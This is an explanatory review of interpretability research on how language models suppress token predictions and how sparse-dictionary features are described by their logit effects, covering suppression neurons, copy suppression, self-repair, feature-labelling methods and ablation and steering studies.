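Their explanation is that these neurons become active when a year is plausible but not certain. Suppose that a year follows a certain kind of phrase 70% of the time, but prediction neurons have raised the total probability of years to 90%. Lowering the logit of every year by 1.35 brings the total down to 70% and reduces the average loss for predicting whether a year comes next from 0.76 to 0.61. When a neuron that made this correction was active, a year would follow 70% of the time, even though years are rare in ordinary text.

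Because several neurons often act on the same set, Gurnee and colleagues propose that they form an ensemble. Each neuron gives an imperfect estimate of whether a year comes next, and the errors are partly independent, so the sum is more accurate and better calibrated than any single estimate. (A model is well calibrated if the tokens it gives a probability of 70% turn up about 70% of the time.)

The timing of the activations is only weak evidence for an ensemble, because almost any useful suppression neuron would have the same timing. Lowering a token's probability when it is already 0.0002 barely changes the loss, so training does little to produce neurons that do this.

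The hypothesis also leads to predictions that are easier to prove wrong. The neurons for years should differ in their activations, because combining neurons with nearly identical activations would gain nothing. Removing the neurons that suppress years should make the model overconfident about years in particular, and unchanged calibration would count against the hypothesis. Gurnee and colleagues did not run this ablation.

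The results from Lad and colleagues' "-ing" classifiers fit the first prediction, since groups of neurons did better than single neurons. But a classifier can use a neuron that is inactive before "-ing" as well as one that is active, so these results do not confirm the timing that Gurnee and colleagues observed.

Lad and colleagues also found that in some Pythia models, the entropy of the logit-lens prediction rises in the final layers, where suppression neurons are most common. They suggest that suppression neurons may be making overconfident predictions less confident. But entropy neurons could have the same effect, and this measurement can't distinguish between the two types of neuron.

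Suppression can make a prediction more or less certain. In the four-token example, lowering "cat", the most likely token, by 2 raises the entropy from 1.16 to 1.28. Lowering "the" by 2 instead reduces it to 0.95. The same neuron could therefore sharpen one prediction and flatten another, depending on whether the tokens it suppresses are the most likely ones.

### Removing the current token

Some neurons seem to suppress a word that the model has just read. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) searched Meta's OPT models (125 million to 66 billion parameters) for neurons that detect particular tokens. A neuron qualified if it was active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons, most of which detect variants of a single word.

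Multiplying these neurons' output weights by the unembedding shows that more than 80% of the neurons suppress the tokens that activate them, compared with about half expected for random directions. For example, a neuron in layer 5 detects "weather", promotes " patterns" and " conditions", and suppresses "weather". Another detects "school" and promotes "girl", "boy" and " district".

Voita and colleagues interpret neurons that suppress the current token as making room for the prediction. The residual stream starts as a representation of the current token and has to end as a representation of the next one. Researchers had assumed that later additions to the stream outweigh the information about the current token, but these neurons appear to remove it explicitly. In a model with tied embeddings, this removal would also stop the current token's own embedding from giving it a high score as the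 next token.

It is unclear how general this removal is. Gurnee and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and a small Pythia model, almost all of the most frequently active neurons write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they detect. These neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the network, but they can't be single-word detectors, because those are rarely active. In the gated models that Gerstner and Schütze studied, removal is typical only in the final layers.

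The token detectors are also in the first half of OPT, so they don't explain why suppression neurons are so common at the end of a model. Since the evidence comes from their weights, it doesn't show how much the removal affects the final prediction.

### Copy suppression

Attention heads can also suppress tokens. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one head in layer 10 of the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". It also lowers the logit for "Adobe" after "easy-to-guess Adobe", where the correct next word is "passwords".

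The head's weights support this account. For 85% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token puts it among the ten that the head suppresses most. In a simplified test of where the head attends, 96% of tokens receive the most attention when the model is currently predicting them.

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. On ordinary web text, copy suppression alone accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. This is stronger evidence than Gurnee and colleagues have for suppression neurons, because it measures how much of the component's behaviour the explanation covers.

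It is less clear why training produces such a head. McDougall and colleagues discuss three possibilities:

- The head may correct overconfidence. It raises the entropy of the model's predictions and makes the model less overconfident, while most other heads do the reverse.
- It may correct earlier heads that copy too readily. A word that has appeared once in a text is more likely than usual to appear again, so copying is a good first guess that often needs correcting.
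- It may counteract tied embeddings, which tend to make the current token score highly as the next one. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia models have untied embeddings and still show copy suppression, though more weakly.

To test the second idea, they suggest checking whether suppressing heads appear during training at the same time as copying heads. The first two ideas are compatible, since excessive copying is one way for a model to be overconfident.

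An attention head can suppress almost any word, depending on where it attends. A suppression neuron or dictionary feature always acts on the same tokens, so it would take thousands of them to do the same job.

### Self-repair

Ablations that did surprisingly little damage are further evidence of suppression. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer's attention or MLP at a time and measured how each later layer's direct effect on the model's top token changed. When they ablated middle layers, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit, an effect called self-repair.

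Some of the repair came from later attention layers, which promoted the token more strongly. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally suppress the top token but suppressed it less once the components promoting it were removed. When the researchers ablated the attention block at layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the repair came from these MLPs.

Suppose an attention head raises the logit of "baseball" by 1 and a later MLP responds by lowering it by 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If a researcher ablates the head, the MLP stops lowering the logit, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The MLP seems to compensate for the missing head only because it has stopped suppressing the token.

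Copy suppression can also produce self-repair, in which later parts of a model partly make up for a part that was removed. McDougall and colleagues ablated three heads that GPT-2 Small uses to copy the right name into a sentence. For example, John and Mary go to a store, Mary gives someone a bottle of milk, and the model has to supply "John". After the ablation, two suppressing heads had less copying to suppress, and their weaker suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

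Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. Self-repair was common in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For one head in a small Pythia model, the neuron in the last MLP that compensated most at each token usually suppressed the correct token before the ablation and suppressed it less afterwards.

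Rushing and Nanda found that different neurons compensated in different texts. No neuron was among the top ten for more than 16% of the tokens they examined. They suggest that these may be suppression neurons of the kind Gurnee and colleagues described, each suppressing its own set of tokens. That would explain why the compensating neurons vary between texts, but Rushing and Nanda did not check which tokens each neuron suppresses.

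Not all self-repair involves suppression. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream vector, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If S is the scale before the ablation, S′ the scale after it, z the token's original logit and D the change in the head's direct effect, the logit changes by

(S / S′ − 1) z + (S / S′) D

Suppose a token's logit is 15. Losing a direct effect of 0.5 lowers it to 14.5, and a scale ratio of 1.02 then raises it to 14.79. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no later neuron has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, and they treat the figure as a rough guide.

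Self-repair is unlikely to be the purpose of suppression, since models normally run with all their heads intact. Dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, might have made self-repair useful, but the model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it. Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of putting the model in a state it never normally reaches. Late MLPs make the leading token less likely even in an intact model, which is more informative about the purpose of suppression. This fits the idea that they correct overconfidence, but McGrath and colleagues left that question open.

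### Opposite pairs of features

Most dictionaries do not allow negative activations, so they need two features if a model sometimes makes year tokens more likely and sometimes less likely. The two features have opposite logit weights, so if one is a prediction feature, the other is a suppression feature.

Sun and colleagues searched for pairs of opposite features by multiplying the cosine similarity of two features' encoder directions by that of their decoder directions. If both similarities are −0.95, the product is about 0.9. The most frequently active (densest) features mostly score above 0.9, but rarely active features tend to score lower, so a feature that promotes a narrow set of tokens usually has no exact opposite. The pattern held for dictionaries with different activation functions and for both GPT-2 and Gemma 2.

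A dictionary could instead allow negative activations. *AbsTopK* (2025) argues that forbidding them either splits a concept with two opposite sides into two features or loses one of the sides. Its method keeps the k activations with the largest absolute values. One feature could then promote years in one text and suppress them in another, so its weights alone would no longer be enough to tell which it does in a given text.

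It is unclear whether allowing negative activations makes a better dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that it reduced reconstruction error by 30–40% on some synthetic data but increased the error on activations from a language model and a vision model. The increase conflicts with earlier results for the method, and the paper suggests that differences in training may explain this.

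Whether a dictionary needs suppression features also depends on what it reconstructs. Suppose earlier layers raise the logit of "love" by 3 and a later component lowers it by 2. An SAE trained on the residual stream after that component reconstructs only the net increase of 1, which it can represent with a weakly active feature that promotes "love". A dictionary trained on the later component's output has to represent the decrease of 2. Suppression features should therefore be easier to find in transcoders and MLP-output SAEs than in residual-stream SAEs.

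### Evidence for suppression features

The tokens at the bottom of a feature's list are often hard to interpret. Bloom and Lin noted in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* that the top and bottom tokens rarely both make sense. Chance explains part of this. If a feature's weights on 50,257 tokens were Gaussian noise, about a dozen tokens would still lie more than 3.5 standard deviations below the mean. A page that displays the ten lowest tokens will therefore show some that look extreme even if the feature suppresses nothing.

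*Circuit Insights* uses a language model to describe features from lists of the tokens they promote and suppress, with a warning in the instructions that both lists may contain noise. One example in those instructions is a feature that responds to "on", promotes "behalf" and suppresses "on" and "in". This resembles the neurons in OPT that suppress the tokens that activate them, but a single example can't show whether the pattern is common among features.

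Most tests of features also focus on promotion:

- Cho and colleagues measured whether removing a feature for a single token lowers that token's logit. It did so significantly in 178 of the 208 layers they tested across several models and dictionaries. They did not run a matching test for features that suppress a token.
- Liu and Deng measured how much the logit of a feature's top token changes after ablation, but ignored whether it rose or fell. They did not test the bottom tokens.
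- The output score of Arad and colleagues and the first-letter test of Sun and colleagues do not single out suppression either.

The evidence for suppression features is much weaker than the evidence for suppression neurons. Researchers have found suppression neurons at a consistent depth in many models, and have some evidence about when they are active. The suppression features that Bloom and Lin describe come from one layer of one small model. These features seem to act on broader sets of tokens than the neurons do, and no one has confirmed their effects by ablation.

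Transcoders give the best reason to expect narrower suppression features. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron in Gemma 3 4B with matching transcoder features usually has one for its positive activations and one for its negative activations. If the neuron promotes a small set of tokens when its activation is positive, the feature for negative activations should suppress roughly the same set, though they did not test this.

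Researchers could test whether late transcoder features with high kurtosis and negative skewness suppress tokens by ablating each feature where it is naturally active. If they do, the logits of each feature's bottom tokens should rise relative to the average logit.

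## Why describe a late feature by its effect on logits and not by the text that activates it?

A dictionary has too many features for people to label by hand. Instead, researchers usually collect passages that strongly activate a feature, show them to a language model (the explainer), and ask it what the passages have in common. This works well for a feature that detects Arabic script, but it can fail for a late feature that promotes a word, because the same word can follow many kinds of text.

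*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) describes a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. Activating the feature makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. The feature's label scored 0.6 on a test of whether a language model can use the label to recognise activating passages. Random labels score about 0.5 and typical ones about 0.74.

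### The argument for describing effects

A feature that promotes words about reputation might activate in a news story about a scandal, a restaurant review or a biography of a scientist, which have little in common except what could come next. To describe the feature by its input, the explainer has to notice that reputation is a likely next topic in each passage, which means repeating some of the computation from the model's earlier layers. Describing the effect only requires noticing that the promoted words are related. Paulo and colleagues expect input descriptions to become harder to write as models become more capable, while effect descriptions may stay easy for some features.

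Depth matters for a similar reason. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, numbered from 0, so a feature in the residual stream after layer 22 depends on 23 layers and has only three ahead of it. A description of its input has to summarise what those 23 layers do, while a description of its effect has to summarise only the last three. For a feature after layer 2, the numbers are reversed, and later layers may overwrite what it promotes, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes of the logit lens in general. This favours describing late features by their effects and early features by their inputs. It also fits Arad and colleagues' finding that late features in Gemma 2 align with the tokens they promote and no longer with the tokens that activate them.

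The third reason is that researchers often want to know what will happen if they remove or amplify a feature. Liu and Deng argue that researchers can't learn this from a description based on activating text, even an accurate one, because it is only a record of which passages and activations occur together. For example, someone who knows that a feature is active in restaurant reviews still doesn't know what the model would write differently without it.

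Logit weights at least give a prediction of this difference, though they don't measure it either. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) judges interpretability methods by whether they let researchers steer a model towards a topic without damaging its text. In its deliberately simple tests, the logit lens generally did better than the other methods.

### Testing descriptions on inputs and outputs

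Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three ways of describing a feature. In each case, a language model writes the description, but it sees different evidence:

- MaxAct uses passages on which the feature is strongly active.
- VocabProj uses the 50 tokens with the highest logit weights and the 50 with the lowest.
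- TokenChange amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random prompts, then uses the 20 tokens at each end of the list of average logit changes.

VocabProj covers only the direct effect, while TokenChange also includes effects that pass through later layers.

The researchers tested each description in two ways. For the input test, another language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. A sentence's activation is that of its most active token, and the description passes if the first five sentences have a higher average activation than the other five. A bad description can pass far less than half the time, because a sparse feature will often be inactive in all ten sentences, and the resulting tie counts as a failure.

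For the output test, the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature's activation fixed at each of two positive and two negative values, which produces 12 short texts. The researchers produce two more sets of 12 by steering with two random features, one for each set. GPT-4o mini then reads the description and picks the set that seems to match it best, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. To make the features comparable, the researchers chose activation values that shift the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount.

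They drew 40 random features from every layer of each dictionary, which gave 4,160 features for Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 for GPT-2 Small. They also tested 2,560 MLP neurons from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, with the input test first. "Residual" and "MLP" refer to what the SAE reconstructs.

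| Features | MaxAct (input / output) | VocabProj (input / output) | TokenChange (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 56.4 / 49.6 | 20.2 / 48.2 | 25.4 / 53.1 |
| GPT-2 Small, residual | 44.4 / 44.1 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 25.4 / 43.4 |
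| GPT-2 Small, MLP | 39.7 / 34.0 | 6.3 / 38.3 | 6.1 / 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 |

MaxAct did best on the input test in every row. The output scores are more mixed, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues report the opposite pattern from the input test across all models and types of feature. VocabProj beat MaxAct on the output test in four of the seven rows, but its lead exceeded the margins of error only for Gemma's residual features and Llama's neurons. MaxAct was clearly ahead of VocabProj for Llama's residual features. TokenChange had a higher output score than MaxAct in six rows, though by only 0.2 points in one.

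Llama's untied embeddings may explain part of this. They leave VocabProj with little usable information in the early layers, while TokenChange can still detect the effects those features have through later layers. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The scores in the table are also averages over all layers, while the argument is only about late features. VocabProj's scores on the output test gradually improved with depth, as the argument implies, so the averages probably understate how well logit weights describe late features.

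Some output scores are close to the 33% expected from guessing. MaxAct reached only 35.1% for Gemma's MLP features and 34.0% for GPT-2's. Poor descriptions may not be the only cause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a single MLP changes the residual stream only gradually, which would make its features harder to steer with. Even a perfect description won't help the judge if steering barely changes the text.

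The output test also suits descriptions made from lists of words, because the judge's instructions are to look for the words and themes in the description. That is fair if the goal is to predict steered text, but the test is weaker evidence of what a feature does at its normal strength in ordinary text.

Six graduate students who rated descriptions of 100 features from Gemma 2 2B broadly agreed with the automatic test. They preferred MaxAct for describing inputs and VocabProj for describing effects. VocabProj scored slightly lower on effects than in the automatic test, perhaps because people find it hard to spot small changes across many texts.

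### Practical advantages

Describing a feature's effect on logits takes much less computation than describing the text that activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that applying MaxAct to 25,000 short passages to describe all of Gemma 2 2B's MLP neurons takes about 140 times as much computation as using VocabProj, and about 390 times as much as using TokenChange. A larger sample of text would widen the gap.

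A feature's effect can also be described when no known text activates it. These "dead" features make up as much as 29% of some Gemma 2 dictionaries. The researchers built prompts for 1,850 of them from their VocabProj and TokenChange results. These prompts activated 62% of the dead residual features and 9% of the dead MLP features. For example, a prompt about "Player Agency" and branching narratives activated a layer 23 feature whose top tokens related to games and players.

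Most of the revived features were activated by a prompt made of a start marker and a single token, which is not much like ordinary text. The method may also work unusually well in Gemma 2, where tied embeddings often make the tokens that a feature promotes similar to those it detects.

Describing a feature by its effect on logits works only if that effect can be put into words. A feature that tracks a token's position in the text, for example, would be hard to describe with a list of tokens. The nullspace features in Gemma's last layer are also hard to describe this way.

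### How often do the two descriptions agree?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand, half from residual-stream SAEs and half from MLP SAEs.

| Relation | Share | Example from activating text | Same feature from logit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, such as horror and fantasy | Genres of storytelling, such as horror and suspense |
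| Composition | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
| Abstraction | 23% | Bird species and wildlife activities | Birdwatching and ornithology |
| Different | 13% | Notable places, organisations or events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalisation |

In the "composition" group, the two descriptions cover different aspects of the feature that make sense together. For instance, text about a political event often goes on to say when it happened. In the "abstraction" group, the promoted tokens express a broader idea than the activating text. In the last group, the researchers found no clear relation between the two descriptions.

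The choice of description matters because the two often differ. They were similar for fewer than half of the features, and the true share may be lower, because the comparison only used descriptions that had passed both tests. That would leave out many features with one wrong description. The sample also covers all depths, so it doesn't show how often the descriptions agree in late layers, where they should differ most if the argument is right.

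### Scoring a description by intervention

Paulo and colleagues tested more directly whether features that are hard to describe by their inputs are easier to describe by their effects. They call their method intervention scoring:

1. Collect passages that end at a token where the feature is active.
2. Amplify the feature on ten of these passages, and show an explainer the tokens whose probabilities rise most. The explainer writes a short description, such as "numbers".
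3. Let the model continue 30 other passages by up to eight tokens, with and without the amplified feature.
4. Ask another language model how probable the description is, given each continuation.

The score is the average over the passages of

log p(description | amplified text) − log p(description | normal text)

Suppose the scoring model gives the description "reputation" a probability of 0.001 after a normal continuation and 0.02 after an amplified one. The description is 20 times as probable after the amplified one, so this passage adds log 20, or about 3.0, to the score. A description that fits both continuations equally well adds nothing. A strong enough intervention could force the model to repeat one word, which would make almost any feature look easy to describe, so the researchers compared features at a fixed intervention strength.

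They then compared these scores with "fuzzing" scores, which measure how well a description of a feature's input helps a language model judge whether the tokens highlighted in a passage activate the feature. At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the two scores was slightly negative. As the argument predicts, many features with poor input descriptions had effects that were easy to describe. But the correlation was weak, and it nearly disappeared in the early layers and at the last layer. In the early layers, this is because intervention scores are generally low. Paulo and colleagues are unsure why it happens at the last layer.

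Intervention scores were higher in later layers, probably because these are closer to the output. To check whether an explainer could find a theme in the tokens promoted by anything added to the residual stream so late, Paulo and colleagues tested an SAE with random weights. The effects of its features were hard to describe even in late layers, so being close to the output is not enough to produce a coherent effect.

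Other results in the same paper count against a strong version of the argument. Fuzzing scores and the similar scores for recognising activating passages were lowest in the first few layers and then stayed roughly constant. If the activating text of most late features had no recognisable pattern, these scores should have fallen towards the end of the model. The "reputation" feature may therefore illustrate a real but limited problem, since an explainer seems able to describe the inputs of many late features about as well as those of a middle-layer feature.

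### "Say X" labels

Some labelling tools now take a feature's effect on logits into account. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced one such method for Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionary features. The site's previous main method used only activating text. The new one also shows the explainer the tokens with the highest logit weights and the tokens that immediately follow the most active ones. If the explainer finds a pattern in the following tokens, it labels the feature "say" plus the pattern, similar to how Ameisen and colleagues label output features in attribution graphs.

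Logit weights helped the new method label a transcoder feature at layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B. The old method had described the feature as a mixture of locations, political words and code. Its top tokens by logit weight were all cities, and the new method labelled it "cities".

A feature at layer 20 is a more awkward example, because its "say 8" label came entirely from the activating text. The old method labelled the feature "citation numbers", even with a stronger language model as the explainer. The new method chose "say 8" because an "8" followed the most active token in every example, but the feature's top logit weights had nothing to do with 8.

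This shows that activating examples can reveal what an output feature may be doing, if they include the next token and the explainer takes it into account. The usual method may therefore fall short partly because it puts all the emphasis on the active token. An explainer shown a highlighted bracket or comma would naturally describe brackets and commas.

But seeing which token follows does not show that the feature caused it. The layer 20 feature might promote "8" through the five layers after it, an effect its logit weights would not show, or it might lower the probability of "8". If suppression features have the same timing as suppression neurons, a list of following tokens can look the same for a feature that promotes "8" and one that suppresses it. Ablating the feature and measuring the change in the logit of "8" would show the feature's effect.

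Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also use labels for suppression in *SAE Interprets MoE*. They studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer sends a token through 8 of 128 small networks instead of one large MLP. They trained SAEs with about a million features on the outputs of layers 4, 30 and 46 (of 48) and labeled the features with a language model.

The labeller receives the five passages that activate a feature most strongly, five more chosen at random, and the ten tokens with the highest logit weights and the ten with the lowest. A feature that promotes "however" gets the label "Say however", and one that suppresses full stops gets "Don't Say period". The labeller may also return "Uninterpretable", which should reduce the number of invented themes. Zhuo and colleagues give the same reason as above for relying on logit weights, that the text activating output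 features is often diffuse.

The labeller also receives the feature's depth. Its instructions describe features in shallow layers as responding to surface patterns and those in deep layers as shaping the output, with "say X" as an example. The labeller is meant to use depth only as a tiebreaker and to override it when the other evidence is clearer.

Even so, such a prompt can build the expected pattern into the labels. Suppose a feature is active on words of contrast and has "however" and "but" among its top tokens. Given the same evidence, the labeller might call it "contrast words" at layer 4 and "Say however" at layer 46. If someone later counted the "Say" labels in each layer and found more near the end, part of the increase would come from the instructions. Neuronpedia's labels could mislead in a similar way, because Lin applied the new method only to layers 16 to 25 of Gemma 2 2B.

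This is not a problem for the conclusions of Zhuo and colleagues, who use the labels to study what each of the 128 small networks at layer 30 specialises in. It would matter for anyone who used such labels as evidence about where output features appear. A simple check would be to label the same features again without the layer information, or with a false layer number, and count how many labels change.

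### Why the activating text still matters

Logit weights show how an active feature affects the next token, but not which text activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that promotes the idea of war but activates mostly on text about business and finance, especially competition. Neither fact describes the feature well alone, but together they suggest that it represents expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

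A dictionary could easily have another feature that promotes "war" in text about military history. The two features might have almost identical logit weights, so they would get the same label if described by those weights. Someone who wanted to stop the model from using war as a metaphor for business would need to know which was which. This is also a reason not to treat the trigger as merely the cause of a feature's activity, since promoting "war" plays a different part in the model's predictions in each context.

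The test scores support using both kinds of evidence. In all seven groups of features, the explainer's descriptions scored higher on the input test when they were based on data from all three methods than when they were based on any single method. For GPT-2's residual features, the combined data scored 60.4%, compared with 44.4% for MaxAct alone. Data on what a feature promotes seems to improve descriptions of what activates it, although the combined method also used a different prompt, which could account for some of the gain.

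Writing the three descriptions separately and then joining them worked better on the output test. The joined descriptions beat each method used alone in five of the seven groups, including Gemma's residual features, where they scored 66.9% against 56.5% for VocabProj. VocabProj alone did about one point better than the joined descriptions on GPT-2's MLP features and Llama's neurons.

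## How well do a feature's logit weights predict what it causes?

A description based on logit weights is useful only if the feature has the effect its weights predict. Researchers can calculate that effect almost exactly for features after a model's last layer. For features at earlier points in the model, the layers that follow can change the effect, so researchers have to remove or amplify the features and measure the effect directly.

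### After the last layer

Let x be the residual stream vector after the last layer. An SAE trained there splits it into

x = b + Σ aⱼ dⱼ + e

where b is the decoder bias, aⱼ and dⱼ are the activation and decoder direction of feature j, and e is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Once the final normalisation has divided x by its scale s, its learned weights and the unembedding act on each term of the sum separately. In Gemma and Llama models, a feature with activation a therefore contributes

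a w(v) / s

to the logit of token v. Here w(v) is the feature's logit weight without the usual division by the scale of d.

Removing the feature has a slightly different effect, because it also changes the scale from s to s′. The token's logit z(v) then changes by

(s / s′ − 1) z(v) − a w(v) / s′

The first term is the same rescaling that accounts for part of self-repair. Suppose "dog" has a logit of 15 and "cat" a logit of 14, and a feature contributes 3 to "dog" and nothing to "cat". If the feature's vector is a fifth as long as x and perpendicular to the rest of x, removing the feature shrinks the scale by about 2%.

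| | "dog" | "cat" | Lead of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| After subtracting its contribution | 12 | 14 | −2 |
| After rescaling as well | 12.25 | 14.29 | −2.04 |

The logit of "cat" rises by 0.29 even though the feature has no weight on it, but the lead of "dog" changes almost exactly as predicted. Rescaling is a small correction for a feature like this one, but it can account for most of the effect of the nullspace features in Gemma 2's last layer, whose direct effect on the logits is tiny.

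Gemma 2 also limits its logits to between −30 and 30 by replacing each logit z with 30 tanh(z / 30). Adding 2 to a logit of 0 raises the capped logit by about 2, but adding 2 to a logit of 30 raises it by only 0.8. In the example, the cap would reduce the change in the lead from 3.04 to 2.49. The cap never changes which token has the highest logit, but the tokens with the highest weights may no longer be the ones whose logits change most.

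### One layer earlier

If a feature writes its vector just before the last layer, the attention block and the MLP in that layer can both respond to it. With J_A and J_M again standing for these responses, and leaving aside what attention carries between positions, the feature's effect on the final vector is approximately

a (d + J_A d + J_M d + J_M J_A d)

The logit weights describe only the first term, d. The other terms are the attention block's response to the feature, the MLP's response to the feature, and the MLP's response to the change in the attention block's output. If the feature directly adds 3 to the logit of "dog" and the MLP responds by subtracting 1, the total effect is 2, and the logit weights overstate it by half. The late MLPs involved in self-repair seem to lower the logit of a token that is already leading.

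The extra terms also depend on the text, because J_A and J_M depend on everything else in the residual stream. A feature's total effect may therefore vary with context, even though its logit weights are fixed. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses a similar approximation to explain why the effects of steering can vary. These effects are stable only if the later layers turn the feature's vector in roughly the same direction in each context.

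The approximation also holds only for small changes. Ablation removes only what a feature already contributes to the stream, whereas steering may add several times the feature's natural activation. Logit weights could therefore predict the effects of ablation well but those of steering badly.

### Removing features

Liu and Deng ran an ablation test on features they call semantic, whose lists of top tokens are coherent and sharply peaked. They took 100 of these features from each of eight layers in Gemma 2 9B and eight in Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, they found the passage that activated it most strongly, cut the passage off at the token where the feature's activation peaked, and set that activation to zero. They then measured how much the logit of the feature's top token changed.

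As a control, they removed a feature that had failed all three of their coherence tests but was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. They found such a control for 51 to 99 of the 100 features in each layer, depending on the layer. The table shows results for some of the layers.

| Model and layer | Pairs | Median change, semantic feature | Median change, control | Semantic feature had the larger effect |
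|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 5 | 89 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 93 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 30 | 96 | 2.13 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 40 | 83 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 92 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 65 | 2.93 | 0.09 | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 30 | 51 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

Across the 16 layers, the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. Median changes ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for controls. A change of 7.1 multiplies a token's odds by more than 1,200, so at least some late features strongly affect the token at the top of their list.

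These figures describe each feature at its maximum activation. If a feature's typical activation were a quarter of that, its direct effect would be about a quarter as large. A change of 7.1 would become 1.8, which would still multiply the odds by about six.

The controls probably exaggerate the contrast. Liu and Deng matched the length of the decoder directions but not the activations, so they compared a semantic feature at its peak with a control that merely happened to be active. They also measured both effects on the semantic feature's top token, which there was no particular reason to expect the control to affect. A second measurement partly answers this objection, because the change in the whole next-token distribution was also far larger for semantic features. The median KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.02 to 0.38 for semantic features and at most 0.005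 for controls. But the difference in activation could have inflated this result too.

The layer 5 result is surprising because Cho and colleagues found that removing early single-token features in Gemma 2 2B hardly lowered the token's logit on average. But Liu and Deng ignored the direction of each change. If removing early features raises the token's logit in some texts and lowers it in others, the average change could be close to zero even though the typical change is large. This is only a possible explanation, since the two studies also used different models and texts.

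The effects increase towards the end of both models, which could be because fewer layers remain to interfere or because late features write longer vectors. Comparing each measured change with the value of a w(v) / s for that feature and passage would help separate these explanations. If the logit weights predict effects well in late layers, the two numbers should be close there and further apart in earlier layers. Liu and Deng did not make this comparison, and they tested only one token from each list.

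### Steering with features

A feature has a high output score if strong steering with it makes one of its top 20 tokens likely. Arad and colleagues tested whether such features are also better for steering longer text. They steered Gemma 2 models as they continued 50 neutral openings, such as "She saw a", and counted how often the feature's top 20 tokens appeared in the next 20 tokens.

Without filtering, these tokens appeared about 0.5 to 0.6 times per text on average. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Depth explains part of the gain, because unfiltered features from the later layers alone averaged about 0.8.

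The test is somewhat circular because the output score and the count use the same 20 tokens, and one of the 50 openings is the prompt used to calculate the score. The result mainly shows that an effect on the next token at very high strength carries over to longer texts at more moderate strengths.

Arad and colleagues also found that when they steered with a feature that had a misleading top token and a high input score, the model tended to write words that often follow that token, even if the feature also had a high output score. For example, a feature with "entered" at the top of its list produced "into", and one with "missions" at the top produced "statement". As with the "primary" feature, the model may be continuing from the top token, but here the feature's own list includes the word the model writes and only ranks it too low.

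### How much does filtering help?

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues released in 2025, is a more independent test of steering. It pairs each concept with an SAE feature and amplifies that feature while the model answers an instruction. Another language model then gives the answer separate ratings from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, the fluency of the text and its relevance to the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

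Arad and colleagues used 1,000 of these pairs from two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The table compares their scores with the published AxBench results. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights, and ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled examples.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
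| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
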